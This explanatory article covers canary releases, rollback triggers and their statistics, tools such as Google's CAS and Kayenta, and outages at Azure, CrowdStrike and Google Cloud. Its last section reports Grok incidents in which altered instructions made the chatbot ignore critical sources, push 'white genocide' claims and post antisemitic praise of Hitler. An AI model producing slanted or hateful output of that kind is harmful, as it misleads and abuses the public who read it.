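# Canary releases and percentage rollouts for AI model updates

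## What a canary release is

In a canary release, a firm gives a new version of its software to a small share of its users or machines, watches how it behaves there, and extends it to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. Operators of websites, phone apps and cloud services do this routinely. The name comes from coal miners, who carried caged canaries underground because the birds, being small and breathing fast, succumbed to toxic gas before people did. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, notes that firms were using the practice before the name was familiar, and that some engineers call it a phased or incremental rollout.

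Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's manual on keeping large online services running, defines canarying as a "partial and time-limited deployment of a change in a service", together with an evaluation of that change. The canary is the part of the service that receives the change, and the control is the rest, which keeps the old version. A firm that sends a new version to 5% of its users but never compares them with the other 95% does not meet this definition, and it learns nothing from the slower release.

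Firms test software before they release it, but a test environment never quite matches the real one. Maintaining a full replica of the live system is "challenging and perhaps impossible", according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), and real users send requests that no tester thought of. Google traces most of its incidents to new code or new configuration. Releasing a faulty change everywhere at once exposes all users to its defects.

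### How the process works

According to Google, a canary process needs a way to deploy the change to a subset of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a way to connect that judgment to the release.

A team can choose the subset using arithmetic on account numbers. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes a games team that turns on a new algorithm for a random 1% of players. The team could do this by dividing each player's ID by 100 and taking the players with one particular remainder, so that each player gets the same version on every visit. Such a group is called a cohort. A firm may also start with a cohort that isn't random, such as its employees, volunteers or one region. According to *Canary Release*, Facebook shows new versions to its employees first. Employees can report faults before the public sees them, but they are a poor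 sample of the public, and Hodgson uses the term "canary release" only for random cohorts. A single region can be a poor sample too. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, a paper from Uber, point out that a feature that did well in a couple of cities can still do damage in the rest.

A team judges a canary release by comparing errors, crashes or response times in the canary and control groups over the same period. Chance alone makes the two groups differ a little, so the team has to decide how large a difference counts as a fault, which is itself a statistical problem.

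Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has automated the decision to undo a release. In a 2020 article that AWS (2021) submitted to the US standards agency NIST, the engineer Clare Liguori explains that nobody actively watches most of the company's deployments. If an alarm goes off during one, the system returns the service to the previous version, which is called a rollback. The alarm also pages an engineer, who often arrives to find the rollback already under way.

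After a canary passes, the new version usually goes to a larger share of users rather than straight to everyone, which is called a percentage rollout. Zhao and colleagues give a five-day example in which the new version reaches 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Until the last day, they compare the canary only with a control group of the same size. They do this to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which pooling data gives a misleading result. Suppose an app crashes more at weekends, and the canary is small on Friday and large on Saturday. If the two days are pooled, the canary looks worse than the remaining users, even if both groups run identical software, because a larger share of its sessions fell on Saturday. This doesn't happen when the two groups grow at the same rate.

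A soak period, which AWS calls "bake time", is a fixed time that a version must run at one stage before it may advance to the next. It is needed because some faults appear only after hours of use or under heavy load. A typical AWS pipeline starts with "one box", a single machine or its equivalent, which serves at most 10% of the requests in its region, and waits at least an hour. It then moves through groups of regions, starting with a quiet one, where a fault would affect few customers, followed by a busy one, where customers are likely to exercise all the new code. The wait is at least 12 hours after the first region and two to four hours after each later group, and the full rollout takes four or five business days. Other operators wait longer. Google Cloud's *About rollout sequencing with custom stages* describes soak periods that customers can set to as long as 30 days per stage. It gives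 the example of a community bank that allots three days each to its testing systems, its staging systems and a quiet production region, then four days to a busier region, before it upgrades its most important region.

### Error budgets and the 1% example

Before engineers can decide how much damage a bad release may do, they have to decide how much failure they can tolerate overall. They express this as a service level objective (SLO), a numerical target for reliability, such as successful answers to 99.9% of requests. Google's *Implementing SLOs* rules out a target of 100%. Users reach a service through phones and networks that fail more often than the service does, so they would not notice the last fraction of a percent. Change is also the leading cause of outages, so engineers held to a 100% target could never update the service.

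The error budget is 100% minus the SLO. A service with a 99.9% SLO that receives 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, so an outage with 1,500 errors uses up half the budget. Under the rule in Google's *Embracing Risk*, teams may keep releasing new versions while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, releases stop while engineers work on reliability.

Google uses the budget to show what a canary saves. Suppose a new version fails 20% of the requests that reach it. If the firm deploys that version everywhere, 20% of all requests fail. If the firm sends it only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is

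0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

If the service's 3 million requests are spread evenly, it receives about 4,500 an hour. A full deployment of the faulty version would then exhaust the four-week budget in less than three and a half hours, whereas the 5% canary would take about 67 hours. If the firm notices the fault and rolls back within half an hour, the full deployment uses about 15% of the budget and the canary less than 1%. But on a graph of the whole service, the canary's 1% error rate can look like ordinary noise, so the firm has to count errors separately for each version.

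Google calls the model very simple. It assumes that load is uniform, that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one, and that the firm can spend its whole error budget on canaries. It counts only the failures that new releases cause, and it allows availability to fall below the objective while the canary runs. Google also plans for the worst case, a release that fails every request, which makes the overall error rate equal to the canary's share of traffic. Google notes in a footnote that a service achieving 99.95% against an objective of 99.9% could therefore run a canary on 0.05% of traffic permanently and still meet its objective, even if every request to the canary failed.

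According to another footnote, total failure is the worst case only for availability, and the analysis leaves out the impact of incidents such as data leaks. Google gives the example of an app that stores people's contacts. Profile pictures that sometimes fail to load are a nuisance that engineers would fix promptly, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the entire service down. An error budget has no natural way of expressing that difference. The worked example in *Implementing SLOs* counts a response as a failure only if its status code is in the 500s, the range servers use to report their own errors, so a page that loads normally but displays a stranger's contacts would count as a success.

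### Practices that resemble a canary

A feature flag is a switch inside a program that turns a block of code on or off for particular users. Many firms run their canaries with flags, but they also use flags to reserve features for paying customers or to shut down inessential parts of a site under heavy load. A flag becomes part of a canary only when somebody evaluates the result. Flags are especially useful on phones, where a firm cannot simply reinstall the old version. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* recommends shipping new functions switched off inside an app and turning them on from the server, so that engineers can turn off a bad one without sending every phone another update.

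A canary release uses essentially the same method as an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on live users, and Google describes canarying as "effectively an A/B testing process". Their purposes differ. According to Zhao and colleagues, a staged rollout is meant to find out whether a feature is causing a regression (something that used to work and no longer does), while a standard A/B test is meant to find out whether the feature is a success. A version that wins an A/B test on purchases, for example, may still crash more phones. Teams monitor crashes, speed and core use of the product continuously during a rollout, but they usually read an A/B test once, at the end, on measures specific to the feature. *Canary Release* advises keeping the two separate, partly because an A/B test can need days to produce a significant result while a canary should finish in minutes or hours. AWS's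 first stage takes one hour but its full rollout takes four or five days, so the two differ less clearly in duration than in purpose.

In a blue/green deployment, the firm keeps two complete copies of its live system. *Blue Green Deployment* (2010), also on Fowler's site, describes how users stay on the blue copy while engineers prepare the new version on the green one, and then a router switches all traffic to green. (Google's manual reverses the colours.) Rollback is quick because the router only has to switch back, although the firm must still deal with transactions that users made in the meantime. The method needs roughly double the equipment, and all users move at once, so no control group remains. Engineers can turn it into a true canary release by moving traffic gradually.

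Without a control, a firm can only compare the new version's results with the old version's from before the release, such as last week's. Google considers this before/after comparison risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any measurement. After a Monday release, the firm may be comparing a working day with a weekend, when people use the service quite differently. If the old version were still running alongside the new one, the same change would appear in both groups, and the firm would not attribute it to the release.

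Replay, at the opposite extreme, exposes no users to the new version. Engineers copy real traffic to it and discard its responses, a technique Google calls traffic teeing. The requests are realistic, but no user reacts to the new version's responses.

### Size, duration and metrics

A larger or longer canary gives better evidence, but it also exposes more people to a fault and delays the next release. Google says these requirements are "mutually at odds" and offers considerations rather than a formula. A team that releases daily cannot run a canary for a week. A canary run when traffic is low will miss faults that appear under heavy load. The more varied the requests, the larger the sample needs to be.

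A small sample can easily miss rare faults. AWS's pipelines can require a minimum amount of use before a version advances, and Liguori gives the example of 100 requests to one particular function. A fault that affects one request in ten will almost certainly appear among those 100, but one that affects one in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of appearing.

For small differences between two groups, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, a paper from LinkedIn, give the relevant mathematics. If a fraction *q* of traffic gets the new version and the rest is the control, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to

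1 / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

This is smallest at an even split, where it equals 4. At 5% it is about 21, and at 1% about 101. Since the margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, it is about five times as large at 1% as at 50%. The paper reports that for almost all of LinkedIn's measures, the benefit of running a test longer shrinks drastically after the first week. In a poll it describes, most LinkedIn staff wrongly thought that two weeks at 5% would be more likely to give a significant result than one week at 10%.

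A long stage at low traffic can expose users to more harm than a short stage at higher traffic. For example, a 1% drop in revenue is too small to detect at 10% of traffic, even in two weeks. Those two weeks expose the equivalent of 1.4 days of full traffic, while two days at 50% expose the equivalent of one day and are enough to detect the loss. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early stages exist to limit risk, and that teams should leave them as soon as the risk looks small rather than wait for statistical significance.

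Unlike LinkedIn, AWS waits longest after deploying to its early regions, because it is looking for failures that are obvious once they appear but take hours to do so. LinkedIn's advice concerns slight shifts in how millions of people behave, which no small stage can measure. A firm that worries about both has to decide which kind of problem each stage should detect.

Google suggests ranking candidate metrics by how well they reflect problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. For a simple web service, it prefers status codes and response time. Processor use is a poor choice because it varies for harmless reasons, and after enough false alarms operators start ignoring the canary or turn it off. But limits that are too loose let bad versions through. Google's compromise is to match the metrics to the stage. The first, smallest canary relies on unmistakable signs such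 as crashes and failed requests, and later stages add subtler measurements once the canary is large enough to support them.

### What an update to an AI service can change

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers even when the model hasn't been updated.

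A model update may change the weights, the system prompt, the default settings or the serving code. New weights can alter the response to anything. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's conversation, and one extra sentence there can affect every answer because each new token depends on all the text before it. Default settings include how randomly the model chooses tokens and how long it works on a problem before it replies. The serving code sends requests to machines, runs the model and picks the tokens.

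Customers may see none of this. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) observe in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers change weights, safety policies and serving systems without changing the address to which customers send requests. In their small trial of Anthropic's Claude models, database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They read this as a sign of an unannounced change to the infrastructure. That may be right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, and they acknowledge elsewhere that ordinary randomness can look like an update.

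Nothing technical prevents a firm from staging any of these changes. AWS already sends configuration through the same staged pipeline as program code, because a bad setting can do as much harm as a bad program, and a system prompt is in effect configuration. For applications built on language models, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends testing a new prompt, sending it to 5–10% of traffic, and watching response times, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. That sample may be too small, since people ask a chatbot about almost anything and varied requests call for larger canaries. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), the literature on canaries concerns software that firms judge by system measurements or usage, and few researchers have formally studied how the method applies to models whose incoming data keep changing.

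## How an automatic rollback trigger decides

A rollback trigger is a rule that stops or reverses a rollout when a measurement crosses a limit. The team sets the rule before the release, and software applies it by comparing a few chosen metrics for the canary and the control over the same period. The software then advances, pauses or reverses the rollout, or calls an engineer.

### Choosing what to compare

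A useful metric reflects the change under test and very little else. In Google's example, a server returns status code 404 when it cannot find a page, so a rise in 404s may mean that the new version broke a page or that someone posted a mistyped link on a popular discussion board. Google suggests leaving codes in the 400s out of the comparison and regularly requesting an address that ought to work. Processor use for a whole machine is a poor metric because other programs also affect it, so it is better to count only the processor time spent on the service's own requests. A chatbot's operator could also take metrics from a grader, an AI model that scores another model's answers for a defined fault.

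The time window for a trigger's metric should be no longer than the canary itself. Google gives the example of a 30-minute canary judged by errors per hour. If an unrelated fault caused errors shortly before the canary began, the hourly figure still includes them, and the trigger may reverse a good release.

### A worked example

Take a service that receives 1,000 requests a second and sends 5% of them to a canary. In five minutes the canary receives

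1,000 × 0.05 × 300 = 15,000 requests.

If a canary receives 15,000 requests in five minutes and the old version fails 0.1% of requests, a healthy canary should produce about 15 failures. A version that fails 20% of its requests produces about 3,000. The healthy count typically varies by about four (the square root of 15) by chance, so almost any sensible limit separates the two cases. If the team sets the limit at 150 failures, or 1% of the canary's requests, the faulty version reaches it in about 15 seconds, although the monitoring system will take longer to collect the figures. If the team had deployed the faulty version everywhere, it would have failed 60,000 requests in the same five minutes.

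The same canary can rarely detect a small increase in the failure rate. If a new version raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, the expected number of failures in the canary rises from 15 to 18, which is well within ordinary variation. Across the whole service, that increase would cause about 17,000 extra failures a day. The count also excludes faults that the server records as successes.

### Google's Canary Analysis Service

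Google makes these comparisons with a central system called CAS. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that CAS evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day, including new programs, configuration and data. CAS never alters the live service. A separate rollout tool installs the change on some machines and requests a verdict from CAS, specifying the canary machines, the control machines and the period to compare. The request can leave out the end of the period, and CAS then sets it. In practice, CAS needs at least five minutes of data.

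CAS divides the evaluation into checks. Each check compares one metric, such as the crash rate, between the canary and the control. A statistical function takes a series of readings from each group and returns a pass or a fail. One request can cover several pairs of groups. For example, a change to a service's front end, the part that users reach, may cause trouble in the back end, so CAS can compare the two front ends and the back ends that serve them.

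Google's Canary Analysis Service (CAS) returns FAIL if any check fails. Otherwise it returns PASS, or NONE if a breakdown in the underlying systems kept it from reaching a verdict. The rollout tool then rolls forward, rolls back or alerts a person. Google left out a confidence score because every rollout tool would have needed its own rules for interpreting it.

CAS can also choose the statistical tests, since Google did not want to require every engineer to know statistics. It may run dozens of tests with different tolerances and check how the same program behaved in earlier releases. If a program's response time routinely shifts by more than 1% during a release, CAS comes to ignore failures of the test that tolerates only 1%. This avoids many false alarms, but it relies on bad behaviour being rare. If an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, CAS eventually treats the fault as normal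 and stops flagging it. Davidovič and Beyer also report incidents in which engineers disregarded a FAIL and released a broken version.

### Kayenta

Kayenta, which Netflix and Google released as open-source software in 2018, gives the canary a score from 0 to 100. It works with Spinnaker, a release-management program from the same two companies. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that the usual arrangement is to start three fresh copies of the new version as the canary and three fresh copies of the old one as the control, and to leave the rest of the live service alone. The control is called the baseline in Kayenta's documentation. Netflix had used a similar layout for some time. A 2015 talk at QCon New York, a software conference, showed 88 servers on the old version, six more as the control and six as the canary.

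The control is started fresh because a program that has run for days differs from one that has just started. For example, it has had time to fill its cache, a store of recently used data that speeds up its answers, so a new canary would look slow beside it even if the two versions were identical. But a small control receives fewer requests than the rest of the service, so its measurements are noisier.

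Kayenta's default judge, the component that does the statistics, applies the Mann-Whitney U test to each metric. The test pairs every canary reading with every control reading and counts the pairs in which the canary's is higher. With 50 readings from each group, the minimum that Spinnaker recommends, there are 2,500 pairs. If the versions behave alike, the canary's reading should be higher in about half of them. The test does not require the readings to follow a bell curve, which is useful because response times rarely do.

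The judge flags a metric only if the difference passes several tests, which are described in Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*. The judge first calculates a 98% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference. The whole interval must lie outside a tolerance band that extends a quarter of the estimated difference to either side of zero. If the canary seems 40 milliseconds slower, for example, the low end of the interval must be above 10 milliseconds. Because the band grows with the estimate, it tests how precise the estimate is, although Spinnaker describes it as a way to ignore small differences. A separate setting determines the minimum size, for example by allowing response time to rise by up to 20%. The change must also be in a direction that the team considers harmful.

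A large increase can go unflagged if it fails the first test. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response time rises by 23%, above the 20% limit, but the canary still passes because the readings vary too much.

The judge then combines the results. Teams sort their metrics into groups, and each group's score is the percentage of its metrics that passed. The overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. Suppose a team has three equally weighted groups, with four metrics for response time, two for errors and two for load. If only one response-time metric fails, the groups score 75, 100 and 100, and the canary scores about 92.

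Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests thresholds of 75 ("marginal") and 95 ("pass"), and a three-hour analysis that produces a score every hour. It presents these thresholds as starting points for teams to experiment with. A score below 75 in any hour fails the canary immediately. A score between 75 and 95 lets the analysis continue, but the last score must be at least 95 for the canary to pass. The canary with 92 would continue past the first hour but fail if it got the same score in the third. Kaul and Phillips describe another arrangement, in which a success continues the deployment, a failure triggers a rollback, and a marginal score goes to a person for approval.

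An average can hide a serious fault. If a team puts twenty metrics in a single group and one fails, the score is 95 and the canary passes, even if the failed metric was the error rate. Teams can prevent this by marking a metric as critical, so that a large enough change in it sets the whole score to 0. The judge also sets the score to 0 when at least half the metrics have no data, so a canary can't pass just because the monitoring broke.

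### Too many metrics and too many looks

Each extra metric is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a team runs twelve independent checks on a healthy version, and each has a 5% chance of failing by accident, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

Under a rule like CAS's, where one failed check fails the release, the team would reject almost half of its good versions. Real metrics tend to move together (a slow database lengthens response times and causes timeouts), so the actual rate would usually be lower, though still above 5%. The team could bring the overall rate back to 5% by cutting each check's false alarm rate to about 0.4%, but each check would then miss more real faults.

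Kayenta's averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If one of twelve metrics in a single group raises a false alarm, the score is 92, which doesn't fail the canary in the first hour but does in the last.

Davidovič and Beyer found that a few key metrics work much better than many, unless a team has done a detailed analysis to justify more. The best metrics are stable while the service is healthy and change drastically when it is not, but such metrics turned out to be "surprisingly rare". A team can measure its false alarms with an A-A test, which Davidovich and Chamley recommend in *Canary analysis*. The team runs the old version as both canary and control, so any failure is a false alarm.

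Checking a single metric repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm. A standard test's 5% false alarm rate holds only if the team runs the test once, at a time it chose beforehand. As data accumulate, the measured difference between two identical versions drifts up and down by chance. A team that checks every minute and stops at the first alarm may end the release over a swing that would have faded with more data. Successive looks share most of their data, so twelve looks at one metric are less likely to raise a false alarm than twelve independent checks. But the risk grows with each look, and with enough looks a false alarm is practically certain.

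Netflix found its own developers repeatedly testing the same canary with Kayenta, whose Mann-Whitney test is valid only if it is run once per canary. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Netflix engineers simulated 100 canaries in which the two groups were identical. They tested for a difference after every new pair of readings, up to 5,000 readings per group. The Mann-Whitney test, set to a 5% false alarm rate, raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 simulations. A sequential test, which is designed for repeated testing, raised none.

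A sequential test demands stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm stays below 5% over all the looks together. Netflix's test works with the whole spread of readings. For each version it estimates the share of readings below every possible value, such as the share of films that start within two seconds, and puts a margin of error around the estimate. It raises an alarm when the margins for the canary and the control stop overlapping at any value. For a single look at *n* readings, with a false alarm rate of *α*, the margin for one version is

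√( ln(2/*α*) / (2*n*) ).

For unlimited looks, the test replaces it with

0.85 × √( (ln ln(e*n*) + 0.8 ln(1612/*α*)) / *n* ).

With *α* at 5% and 1,000 readings, the first formula gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points and the second gives 8.7. A team that checks continuously needs about 4,100 readings to match the precision of a single check at 1,000.

The team can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is clear. In one real canary, Netflix's test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped films from playing on several kinds of device. The engineers say the existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more. They chose both cases as demonstrations, and a service with less traffic would need longer to collect the same number of readings.

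The test also catches faults that an average would hide, such as an increase in the longest waits when the typical wait stays the same. A healthy version may never set off an alarm, so Netflix added a second stopping rule that ends the canary successfully once the data show, at the chosen confidence level, that any remaining difference is smaller than the developer's tolerance.

### Why comparison needs absolute limits

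CAS, as Davidovič and Beyer describe it, tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy. This comparison works badly for metrics that are normally close to zero. If the control crashes once and the canary three times, the crash rate has tripled, but the difference could easily be chance and may not matter. If the control never crashes, the ratio is undefined. In that case, Kayenta skips its limit on the size of the increase and relies on the statistical test alone.

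A comparison can also miss damage that the canary does to the control. The two groups often share a database, and a new version that overloads it will slow down both, so the difference between them stays small. Google therefore advises teams to check absolute measures as well, such as the service level objective.

Small losses can also accumulate over many releases. Suppose a trigger allows each new version to be up to 5% slower than the last. Ten releases that each add 4% would all pass, and the service would end up 48% slower. Each release becomes the control for the next, so only a fixed limit on response time would stop the slowdown.

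A fixed limit can trigger the rollback of a release that isn't at fault, because a network failure that affects everyone would also push the canary over the limit. A team can tell the difference by also comparing the canary with a control group. The release is probably at fault if only the canary is performing badly, but an engineer needs to investigate if both groups are. The fixed limit also has to apply to the canary's traffic rather than to the whole service, so CAS adjusts service-wide objectives to the size of the canary.

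### Evidence that canaries prevent incidents

Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich, a Waze engineer, and Chamley, of Google Cloud, report this figure in an article recommending Spinnaker but do not explain how Waze arrived at it. Both companies have an interest in Spinnaker, and nobody appears to have tested the estimate by comparing releases with and without canaries. The pipeline Waze was trying out at the time also had a person confirm each result, so the estimate is weak evidence about fully automatic triggers.

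Google found it very hard to measure how much harm CAS had prevented, because when a canary stops a bad release, nobody learns how serious the outage would have been. The CAS team considered having the system ignore some failed evaluations and let those releases through. It decided against this because many other factors affect an outage's severity, so the results would probably have been unclear. Instead, the team read Google's internal reports on large outages and looked for outages that CAS could have prevented but did not. This showed which features CAS lacked and the value of adding them, but not how many outages it had already stopped.

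Davidovič and Beyer nevertheless conclude that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need such a report. They also say that Google groups that do not use CAS have a noticeably higher rate of these reports, but they give no numbers, and teams that adopt a safety tool may well be more careful in other ways. For faults that show up clearly in the metrics, the arithmetic in the worked example is a stronger argument for canaries than any of these estimates.

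### A current pipeline: Azure Front Door

Microsoft Azure sends most changes through a fixed series of stages. According to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*, a change goes first to canary regions, complete Azure regions that host some of Microsoft's own services and a few invited customers. It then goes to a pilot phase with a wider variety of hardware, and after that it spreads region by region. A central policy, rather than the developers, sets the required health signals and the soak period for each stage. The soak period has to cover the full range of use, since office workers may log on in the morning and gamers in the evening. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises customers to measure these periods in hours and days rather than minutes.

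One Azure service shows how hard that advice can be to follow. Azure Front Door directs internet traffic to customers' websites and applications through more than 210 sites around the world. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, give different waiting times for different kinds of change:

| Type of change | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| The service's own code | About two to three weeks for the full rollout |
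| Shared security data, such as signatures of known attacks | Daily updates, with a soak period of more than 12 hours |
| Customers' settings | 5–10 minutes for the full rollout before the October 2025 outages, about 45 minutes afterwards |

Customers' settings roll out fastest because customers of such networks expect changes to take effect within minutes. The settings still go through a pre-canary stage, a canary stage and a series of expanding waves. At each stage, they advance only if errors and response times stay within strict limits, and the system also rechecks the previous stage. When a rollout is complete, the system saves the new settings as the "last known good" version for automatic rollback.

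On 29 October 2025, faulty settings passed every health check and reached the whole network. The servers crashed only afterwards, when a delayed background task cleared away old settings. By then the system had saved the faulty settings as the last known good version, so an automatic rollback would have restored them. Rebuilding the settings on the servers took about four and a half hours.

Microsoft has since made the servers finish processing new settings before the next stage begins, so a fault of this kind shows up within 10 seconds. It also added stages and lengthened the soak periods, which raised the rollout time to 45 minutes. Each server now has a separate process, called the Food Taster, that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. When Microsoft fed it deliberately faulty settings in a January 2026 drill, it crashed as intended, and the system halted the update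 within about five seconds. By March, rollouts took about 20 minutes and were expected to take 15 by the end of April, according to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

Front Door had another outage three weeks before the October crash. That time the checks blocked a different set of faulty data, but engineers then bypassed them during a manual clean-up. The data spread beyond the canary sites and disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa.

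## Changes that reach everyone without a staged rollout

A staged rollout protects a service only from the changes that go through it. At Azure Front Door, engineers bypassed the checks by hand during a clean-up. At other firms, whole categories of change skip the staged process because nobody thinks of them as releases. A short change to a configuration setting, a data file or a system prompt can have a large effect, even though it seems minor beside a new version of a program. Some of these files also change several times a day, so a rollout lasting four or five days seems absurd. For the purpose of limiting damage, a release is any change that can alter what the running service does, whatever kind of file contains it.

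### CrowdStrike's content update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, includes a sensor that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. CrowdStrike released new sensor code first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, consisted of files that specified which patterns of behaviour the existing code should look for. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data and did not stage them, because it wanted to respond to new threats "at operational speed". Customers who stayed a version behind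 on the sensor were not protected from a bad content file if the older version could read it.

On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a content file with a fault that its tests had missed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this type of content listed 21 inputs, while the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor never tried to read that input. The new file required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read it, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

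CrowdStrike had an automatic validator for these files, but the validator also assumed 21 inputs. The company says it released the file because the content type had passed a stress test in March, it trusted the validator, and four earlier releases had gone well. None of this was evidence about the 21st input, which neither the stress test nor the earlier files had used.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran critical services. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

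A canary is very good at catching this kind of fault. The sensor crashed the computer the next time it received the relevant type of message from Windows, and it is easy to detect that a computer has stopped reporting. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Sending it first to a few hundred of the company's own Windows computers would probably have been enough to reveal the fault.

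CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its content files in stages. A new file must pass canary testing, then moves through successively wider "rings" of machines, with a soak period at each. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company had finished adding these stages by early August. It also began testing every new file instead of relying on the first test of each type.

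### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

Google did stage the code that failed on 12 June 2025. The code was part of Service Control, which checks customers' requests against their quotas and other policies. According to Google's incident report, which the Google Cloud customer Ventrata reposted, Google added a new quota check on 29 May and released it region by region. The new code ran only when it met a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. The code therefore passed every stage without running, and a longer soak period would have made no difference.

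Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a new policy with some blank fields entered the system. Because Google manages quotas globally, it copied the policy to every region "within seconds", according to its report, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). In each region the dormant code read the blank fields and crashed, and it kept crashing each time it restarted.

Google blamed the outage on code that could not handle the missing data and had no feature flag guarding it. With a flag, Google would have turned the check on gradually, starting with its own internal projects. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes the company's conclusion that the fault "would have been caught in staging". That is true only if the blank fields had arrived while the flag was still off for most customers. If Google had finished turning the check on before 12 June,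 the same policy would have crashed every region anyway, so the policy data needed a staged rollout too.

Changing a feature flag is itself a release. According to Google Cloud (2025), a configuration change on 19 May 2025 to Compute Engine, its service for renting virtual machines, switched off a feature flag by mistake and caused problems that lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

### Grok in May and July 2025

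A system prompt is an important setting, even though it is ordinary text that an employee can edit in a minute. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had repeated trouble with the instructions to its chatbot, Grok, which replies publicly on xAI's social network, X, whenever a user types "@grok" in a post. Other AI companies have had similar problems. In April 2026, a prompt change made Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, worse.

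A warning came in February 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), X users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out. He said the system was "working as it should", but the instruction was already live when members of the public found it.

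On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show and it replied about the same subject, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

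xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompts, but it did not say who, or when it reversed the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* puts the episode at several hours on the Wednesday, and the Associated Press also dates the fixes to that day, so the change was probably live for less than 24 hours.

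xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. These remedies cover who may change the prompt and how quickly the company reacts afterwards. They do not include a first stage, so a harmful change that a reviewer approved would still reach everyone at once.

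The July incident began with a change to the code around the model at about 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July, according to *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's full statement. The change added old, discarded instructions to Grok's input. One told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the problem the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change.

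xAI says it tests each new model before connecting it to the bot, and then tests the two together, along with the system prompt. It does not explain whether the July change skipped those tests or passed them. Afterwards the company deleted the old instructions and code, and tested the repaired bot on simulations of the posts that had provoked the worst replies. It promised to publish the new prompt, and said it had added monitoring and "pre-release processes", without describing them.

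The transparency that xAI promised in May did not help in July. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates. Even an automatic copy of the prompt file could have missed these instructions, because xAI said other code added them. An accurate record would have to capture the complete text that the model receives.

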